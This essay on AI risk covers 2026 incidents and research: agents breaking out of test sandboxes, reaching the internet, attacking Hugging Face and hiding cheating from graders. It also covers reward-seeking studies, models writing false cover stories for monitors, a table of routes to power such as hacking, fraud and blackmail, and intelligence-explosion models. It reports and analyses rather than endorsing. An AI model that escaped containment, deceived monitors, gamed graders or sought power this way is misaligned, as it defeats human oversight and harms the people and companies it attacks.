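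*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what OpenAI changed. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models search continually for weaknesses in the barriers around them. Staff must make an evidence-based case that a model is safe, and review that case before the model moves from research to employee use and again before release. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system would have helped in July only after someone gave the order, and OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents had reached the internet.

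### Do models learn to please their grader?

The July agents' interest in their grader suggests that training might teach models to pursue a good score more than what the score is supposed to measure. This is hard to test, because a helpful model and a model that seeks only approval will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, developed a way to test whether a model seeks reward or does what its users or developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Versions from later in the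 run more often chose the behavior the grader would reward.

The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put its grader first. But it covers one run of a fairly old model without the safety training that products receive, and the researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader. So it can't show how strong the tendency is in the systems people now use.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

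Suppose training includes 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind has 100 chances to grow stronger. If the attempts are spread evenly over a hundred kinds instead, it has only ten. A strategy that helps with every kind, such as working out what the grader will reward, can have 1,000 chances in both cases.

This is uncomfortable for developers, because they use varied training to make models more generally capable. But a real wish to help the user would also be useful across many tasks, if graders reliably reward it. Whether this wish or reward-seeking spreads presumably depends on how often the two lead to different behavior during training. A reward-seeking model has an advantage over one that honestly tries and fails whenever a task is impossible or the grader can be fooled.

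### Action beyond instructions and the drive for power

Some AI systems in 2026 did not behave as tools, although their developers had spent years trying to make them follow instructions. METR found agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company.

It is much less clear that the models wanted power. They collected credentials, access and allies, as instrumental convergence would predict, but seem to have done so for the sake of a test result. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that both companies' models had stayed focused on their assigned tests and weren't pursuing independent goals. Anthropic's longer investigation also found no goals beyond the task, and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents tried to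 hide their cheating from the automatic grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they also wanted to fool people.

Some of the July agents also took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. A system that cared most about its own survival or score wouldn't normally do that. But some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose, which weakens the evidence.

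People who fear an AI takeover can reply that their argument doesn't depend on an AI loving power, as MIRI's comparison with Stockfish was meant to show. An agent that treats every barrier as a problem to solve could do great damage while pursuing a trivial goal. The July agents attacked a company over a test that many of them could have passed with simpler cheating. The same persistence would be more dangerous in a more capable agent.

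The reply is right about damage, but a takeover has to last. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has little use for control once the test is over. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended, and METR doesn't report that the agents tried to prevent that. Systems with much longer tasks might have reasons to hold on to what they gain. A system whose goal was to get high scores indefinitely might too, since the surest way to get them would be to control whatever produces the scores. The studies by Højmark, van der Weij and their colleagues make the second possibility more plausible, but nobody has yet seen a model pursue reward beyond the end of its own task.

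The year's evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's belief in ordinary controls is mixed. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its coding product reduced attacks on outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the rate in the original test. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But people made mistakes with the controls at three companies, and OpenAI's agents also found flaws in the controls that nobody knew about. Least privilege, which limits a system to the access it needs, fails if the system can use such flaws to give itself more.

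Drexler's design also depends on keeping services separate, and the July agents overcame that kind of separation. Each had its own limited task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but they found a connection, divided the work and in some cases took assignments from a single coordinating agent. The episode shows that many short, separate jobs can turn into a joint project without anyone planning it. Almost all the agents came from one or two models, though, so it doesn't show that differently built services would combine in the same way.

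Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use, when nobody is telling them to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably true of the most extreme behaviour. But the first agent in OpenAI's account to attack the software around it, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet. When it couldn't open some of the linked files, it tried to break out to the internet to get them. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Both had ordinary office or research tasks that somebody had accidentally made impossible, as often happens to human employees.

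### How close this is to a loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Bengio, appeared in February, before any of these cases became public. It found that experts disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI. The report judged that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control, although they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use.

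Amodei's September warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet updates that finding more than it contradicts it. The International AI Safety Report described the systems of early 2026, while Amodei was forecasting what systems might do between March and September 2027 if companies didn't spend more time on safeguards. He also had evidence that the report lacked, since 1,200 agents had by then organised themselves in a few days without anyone asking them to. He used the forecast to argue for slowing down AI development.

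A swarm would still need abilities that the July agents didn't demonstrate. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end their runs. To take lasting control of the internet, agents would have to copy themselves onto other people's machines, find enough computing power there to keep running, and survive as many companies and governments tried to remove them. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July and reported that Claude didn't copy itself out of the test environment in any of them. Even a successful swarm wouldn't automatically control armies, food supplies or governments, though it could do enormous harm to all of them while people rebuilt their networks.

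## Whether greater intelligence brings power, and how fast

Whether a superintelligent system could turn control of computers into control of society is a separate question from how soon AI could become superintelligent. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years might still think it would need human help as much as any company does, while someone who thinks nobody could stop it might not expect it for fifty years.

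### From thinking to power

A system that only thinks has to find some way to change the world outside its data centre. There are five obvious routes.

| Route | How a very capable system might use it | What would slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Break into computers and copy itself onto them | Defenders with similar AI, and machines that people can unplug |
| Money | Trade, sell its work or commit fraud | Banks and courts that can freeze accounts |
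| Persuasion | Advise leaders, recruit supporters, blackmail opponents | People who compare notes or listen to rival advisers |
| Science | Invent weapons, medicines or machines | Experiments, materials and factories |
| Robots | Run existing machines and build more | A shortage of good robots, parts and energy |

The evidence that greater intelligence brings power is strongest for software, because AI agents have already broken into companies' systems. Science is harder to judge. AI has proved famous theorems, but most inventions, unlike proofs, need a laboratory.

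A simple formula shows how much the physical world matters. Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments, deliveries or construction, and AI does the rest s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If AI thinks 100 times faster than people and waiting for experiments takes up half of a project, the project finishes only about twice as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth, it finishes about nine times as fast, and if it takes up a hundredth, about 50 times. AI could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments or running many at once. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect uneven progress, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology moving much faster than particle physics or drug development.

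### Whether it would need a body

A common objection is that an AI system is only a program that can't arrest anyone or repair a power line, so people will always be able to switch it off.

Powerful people rarely exercise power with their own bodies. A president commands an army by talking and signing papers, and an AI system without a body can similarly send messages, pay contractors and operate machines remotely. Amodei adds that it could, in theory, design robots for its own use. But soldiers obey a president partly because the law requires it. An AI system would lack that authority, so it would have to work through someone who had it, impersonate such a person, or find people willing to serve it knowingly. Even a president's orders can fail, as they did when South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024.

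An AI's lack of a body matters more for keeping power than for gaining it. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people run the power stations, mines and chip factories that supply them. A system that killed those workers, or provoked them into a strike, would soon stop running. The *AI 2027* scenario accounts for this dependence by having its AI wait for a robot economy before it turns on people.

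A brilliant program with no robots is very unlikely to take lasting control overnight. It would need human cooperation until machines could replace human workers, perhaps for years. That dependence protects people only if they notice the danger and act together, and they might build the robots themselves because robots are useful. If societies hand over control step by step, the dependence offers almost no protection, because people will be carrying out the AI's decisions willingly.

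### How AI research could speed itself up

The case that superintelligence could arrive quickly starts with the number of researchers that AI could supply. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include OpenAI's chief scientist, estimate this number for OpenAI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

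Extra researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Models of an intelligence explosion therefore depend on r, the returns to research effort. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, AI software becomes 2^r times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is 2^r times as efficient lets the same chips do 2^r times as much research. If Q is the research done so far, the speed of research is

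dQ/dt = k × Q^r

where k is a constant. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, at 2^r times the speed. It therefore takes 2 / 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. For r = 1.2 that is about 0.87, and for r = 0.7 it is about 1.23.

If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 28 months | 12 months | 7 months |
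| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

When r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. At r = 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, which is impossible, so something outside the model must slow progress before then.

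### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) compares that paper's range for r, 1 to 4, with earlier and later estimates, including a new one.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
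|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.13 |
| Recent AI progress (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.95 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.87 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.84 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.54 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a slowdown. Chan and colleagues average the figures from one study of three fields and find that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

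They also explain why the estimates of r could be too high or too low. The number of chips grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more hardware. That would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

A different problem, according to Tadepalli, is that a huge number of mediocre researchers can't always replace one excellent one. For an explosion to happen, AI has to become cheaper to run and take over the remaining human tasks, both fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI took over tasks fast enough in 85 per cent of runs, became cheaper fast enough in 56 per cent, and did both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion.

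The feedback already exists in a weak form. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for the acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent, but think it has been rising.

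### How much the chips matter

AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. Twenty million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

The model can allow for this by making the speed of research depend on labour to the power a and on chips to the power 1 − a. If the number of chips is fixed, the exponent in the equation falls from r to a × r. With r = 1.2 and a = 0.5, it falls to 0.6, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. At the same r, an explosion would require a above 0.83. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, research stops speeding up once every chip is busy.

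Nobody has good enough measurements to settle whether a software explosion is possible. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already use some small experiments to predict how large models will behave, and AI might find better ways to do this.

The supply of chips is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. So even if chips were the only limit on the speed of research, research could still speed up considerably each year, as long as companies could pay for the chips and power them.

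AI might also increase the supply of computing power. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs, or produces more chips. The two hardware loops are slower because they require new factories, but they would relieve the shortage that could stop a software explosion.

### TasteVal

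Choosing better experiments would also yield more research progress from a fixed number of chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI does this on eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. A model designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

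The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

The models now reach a good result much sooner than they did a year ago, but the quality of their results at the end of an attempt has improved at a steady pace since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. An intelligence explosion would need a long series of further improvements, so this slower trend may be the better guide to whether one could last.

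To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. It found no components that were new to the research literature in these or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so this isn't evidence that people were more original. Forty hours on one chip may just favour combining known methods.

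The problems were also tidier than those in most research. Models could check their progress against a reliable score, and they didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though the sample was too small to confirm the drop.

They then put the recent trend into a forecasting model connected with *AI 2027*. The chance of an explosion driven by better choice of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old, from small and easily checked problems, holds for the largest AI projects.

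### Would progress really explode?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely. They point out that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast, or roughly 25-fold a year. At that rate, if AI now did 1 per cent as much research as people do, it would do a quarter as much after a year and six times as much after two.

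Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort. If the pace of discovery rose with the square root of effort, for example, speeding it up tenfold would take 100 times the effort. At 25-fold growth a year, AI could supply that much effort within about a year and a half of matching human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument can therefore hold even with strong diminishing returns, as long as AI's growth continues and experiments don't hold back progress.

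Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* is more cautious about AI itself. It estimates about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. The paper calls its model back-of-the-envelope and places little weight on the exact numbers.

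Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that leading defences of an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported growth assumptions. He disputes the strong claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Most of the estimates of r are consistent with his doubts, because their ranges include values below 1. Even a reliable estimate above 1 wouldn't establish the strong claim, since r could fall as the remaining improvements became harder to find. But his criticism doesn't rule out a few years of very fast progress, which could be too fast for laws and safety research to keep up with.

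In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the equations used in this debate can exaggerate how explosive growth would be. They treat improvement as continuous, but a better AI can't contribute to further progress until it has been designed and trained. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum, progress can be extremely fast but can't become infinite within a finite period, however much each generation improves on the last.

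Suppose the first generation of AI takes two years to develop, each generation doubles AI's abilities, and each takes half as long as the last. In theory, AI would have infinite ability after four years. If no generation can take less than a month, AI would instead be 64 times as capable after about four years, and would then double in ability every month until it reached some other limit. The largest training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

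Ord also warns that the result can depend on how people measure ability. Chess programs' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This makes it hard to say what "ten times as intelligent" would mean, a problem that affects Thorstad's target as much as the forecasts he criticises.

### What 25 researchers said

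For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

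They disagreed more about how it would happen. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path from coding assistants to automated researchers, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Participants mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A year later, TasteVal suggested that AI can become good at choosing experiments without having ideas that are new to the field.

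Company researchers have seen recent progress up close, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they may have joined because they already believed in it, and their employers need to impress investors. Academics face different pressures. One told the interviewers that people who raised the subject at a university risked looking like crackpots.

The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe, because Field and colleagues chose many of the 182 people they invited for their work on related subjects, and some participants recommended others. Its interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. The interviews took place before the faster improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn found from December 2025, so some participants may since have changed their minds.

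### If AI research speeds up but the world doesn't

An explosion in AI research might not produce a system good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Since AI learns fastest where it can check its answers quickly, it might become superhuman at programming but remain average at running a factory or negotiating a treaty.

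Such a system could gain power through software but perhaps in few other ways, which would make a decisive strategic advantage less likely. Chan and colleagues think that a long gap between narrow and general superintelligence could give societies more time to respond. Hospitals and armies may also adopt new systems slowly, but a system that is superhuman at hacking could attack organizations that haven't adopted it.

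Ord points out that AI progress could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion, if it ran at a constant ten times its present speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the twentieth century at that pace, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the American side would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

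## Why professionals say the concern deserves attention

Some of the people who may one day have to make such decisions quickly have asked governments to prepare for them now. They include researchers and executives at the leading AI companies, as well as academics who don't work for those companies.

### From one sentence to a resignation

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders didn't sign. The statement contains no argument and recommends no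 policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

The Statement on Superintelligence went much further. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, launched it on 22 October 2025. The statement has more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety, and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Signatories disagree about whether this amounts to a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Stuart Russell, who describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal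 call for a global ban. For now the two readings have the same practical effect, because nobody can meet the conditions.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

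Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's complaint was narrower than many retellings suggest. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but didn't call it fake.

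That same week Paul Christiano, who in 2019 had described a gradual loss of control, joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes his warning that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die.

The latest warning comes from more than two dozen anonymous sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a 24 November report. The sources said that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some employees think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

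### The argument from stakes

Much of this concern rests on how much people could lose. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price borrows an example from fellow philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and nobody thinks the doctors are irrational.

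About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone comes to 82 million expected deaths. That is close to the higher estimates of the death toll of the Second World War.

This kind of average doesn't account for whether the loss is permanent. If a disaster were certain to kill 82 million people, 99 per cent of humanity would survive and could rebuild, but after extinction nobody would be left to rebuild or learn from the mistake. The average also leaves out a lasting takeover that killed no one.

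Caution can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if a ten-year delay meant doing without cures that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 60 million people would die who could have been saved, which isn't far below 82 million. The difference is that people can end a delay if it proves to be a mistake. Still, the argument doesn't show that any particular measure is worthwhile. A law that reduced the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save 8.2 million lives on average, while one that didn't change the risk would save none.

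In one set of calculations in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), economists found that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to avoid even small risks of extinction.

### What other industries tolerate

Russell wants governments to demand the same kind of proof from AI developers as they do from reactor builders. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he said people would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the limits for aviation and nuclear power, and the table converts them to yearly figures where necessary.

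| Risk | Limit or estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that stops an airliner flying and landing safely (US limit) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1 in 114,000, for an aircraft that never landed |
| Death from a UK nuclear plant: "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death from a UK nuclear plant: "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million per plant-year | 1 in a million |
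| Extinction from AI, Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 100 million |
| Extinction from AI, if the risk is 1% over a decade | 1% per decade | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Extinction from AI, Hubinger's estimate | more than 10% within a decade | more than 1 in 95 |

A risk of 1 per cent over a decade is about 100,000 times Russell's limit, and Hubinger's estimate is about a million times the limit.

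Russell's figure allows 82 expected deaths a year, so it is less strict than it may sound. For comparison, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a 1975 American study that put the worst possible nuclear accident at 3,000 quick deaths and up to 60,000 later ones from cancer. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident every year, the expected toll would be about 28 deaths a year. So Russell is asking for roughly the standard that nuclear power already has to meet, adjusted for the number of people at risk.

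The comparison is much weaker on evidence. Aircraft engineers establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours by measuring the parts, not by flying for a billion hours. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Nobody has failure rates like these for the safeguards on a superintelligent system, and the safeguards might not be independent, since a system that could fool one monitor could probably fool the next. Testing alone won't provide the missing evidence either. To be 95 per cent confident that a risk is below 1 in 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure, and a single failure would be catastrophic for everybody and leave no chance to continue testing.

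In practice, Russell's standard would prohibit superintelligence until researchers understood it far better than they do now. That may well be the right policy, but it rests on a choice about who bears the burden of proof, not on an estimate of how dangerous the technology is.

AI companies currently use a looser standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that most set thresholds for what a model can do, without estimating how likely or severe harm would be. They also increasingly judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be a rival's model. If every company accepted models up to 10 per cent riskier than the last one on the market, the risk could grow 2.6-fold over ten releases without any single step looking alarming. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering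 to create "a veneer of safety". *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public, not engineers, should decide what failure rate is acceptable.

### Could invented probabilities justify anything?

Multiplying a huge loss by a small probability can produce strange conclusions. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses Bostrom's estimate that the future might hold 10^52 human lives. By that estimate, a project with a 1 in 10^30 chance of securing the future would be worth 10^22 lives on average, over a trillion times as many as are alive today. Anyone who made up a large enough disaster could then demand any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

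Price replies that the problem doesn't arise here, because the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. A 1 per cent chance of losing the 8.2 billion people alive today is enough reason to worry, even without counting 10^52 future people.

The 1 per cent figure is itself disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures are speculation presented as measurement. They point out that governments have to prioritise, and don't worry much about an alien invasion. This is the harder objection because it undermines Price's answer to the other one. If the estimates are worthless, they can't show that the risk is more than tiny.

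Price responds that risk managers constantly work with rough, contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That seems right, if incomplete. Unreliable estimates are no more a reason to believe in a risk of one in a billion than in a risk of one in ten, so anyone who wants to set the concern aside needs grounds for the low figure. Nobody has seen any aliens, which is grounds for a low figure in their case, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, and their agents have already broken into other people's computers. These facts don't yield a number, but they make it hard to put the risk in the same class as the mugger's promise.

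### No proven method of control

Hubinger was most specific about his own field, saying that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. As a head of alignment science, he is well placed to know whether such a plan exists, but less able to know whether someone will find one in time. Amodei's objection to treating disaster as the default applies here too.

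The people Mills interviewed said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon called models' awareness of being tested "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outsiders can't inspect the unreleased models, but the claims fit what the companies themselves have published, including the case in which an OpenAI agent falsely denied weakening its own monitoring.

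In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argues that the problem is much smaller, and that the insiders are talking about one narrow kind of agent, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Ordinary coding agents don't behave that way, he writes, and OpenAI found no severe incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records of their work. He says companies could stop building the dangerous kind today and lose almost no revenue.

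That leaves out the agent that tried to break out to the internet while filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal. Newport's point about revenue is also doubtful, because long, unsupervised work is a large part of what the companies hope to sell.

### Speed and competition

Several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said they signed because AI's progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has spent three years measuring what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Sceptics have been surprised too. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Thirteen months later, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

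Surprise is a good reason to distrust forecasts, including forecasts of doom. People who failed to foresee the last two years of AI progress might also fail to foresee a slowdown. However, underestimating progress would be the worse mistake, because there may be no time to write safety rules if it speeds up, whereas rules written in haste will have wasted some money if it stalls.

Competition is the usual explanation for why people who are worried about AI keep developing it. According to Fortune (2026), Russell says the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. The companies describe their position similarly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its precautions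 will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. The paper adds that when one company adopts weaker or vaguer limits, the others come under pressure to match it.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies were overplaying the extent to which they face purely a coordination problem. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he said in the story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

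The events of that September support both sides. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days and held back a powerful one, without waiting for its rivals. But in the same month, both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models to win customers. A company can evidently withstand a short pause on its own, but nobody has tried a long one. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up, but he worried about what it would do later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead.

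### What insiders' testimony is worth

Insiders have seen models that nobody else has. Price compares them with the engineers who warned in January 1986 that the space shuttle *Challenger* might be lost if it launched in freezing weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Afterwards, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers he surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

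AI researchers are warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet, though, so they lack an advantage the engineers had. The engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved in the cold.

A resignation can at least show that someone's concern is sincere. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Several others had left AI companies before him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely; Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024; and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

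Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million views and Coxon's had more than 100 million, but that doesn't make Coxon's more credible. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible just because people keep encountering it, and this can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

Sincere people can also be wrong, and those who speak up aren't a random sample. Someone who already fears superintelligence is more likely to join an alignment team and more likely to leave it publicly. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They may know more, or a company founded by worried people may also promote worried people. Newport blames the concern on an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it, but the concern could come from that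 ideology and still be correct.

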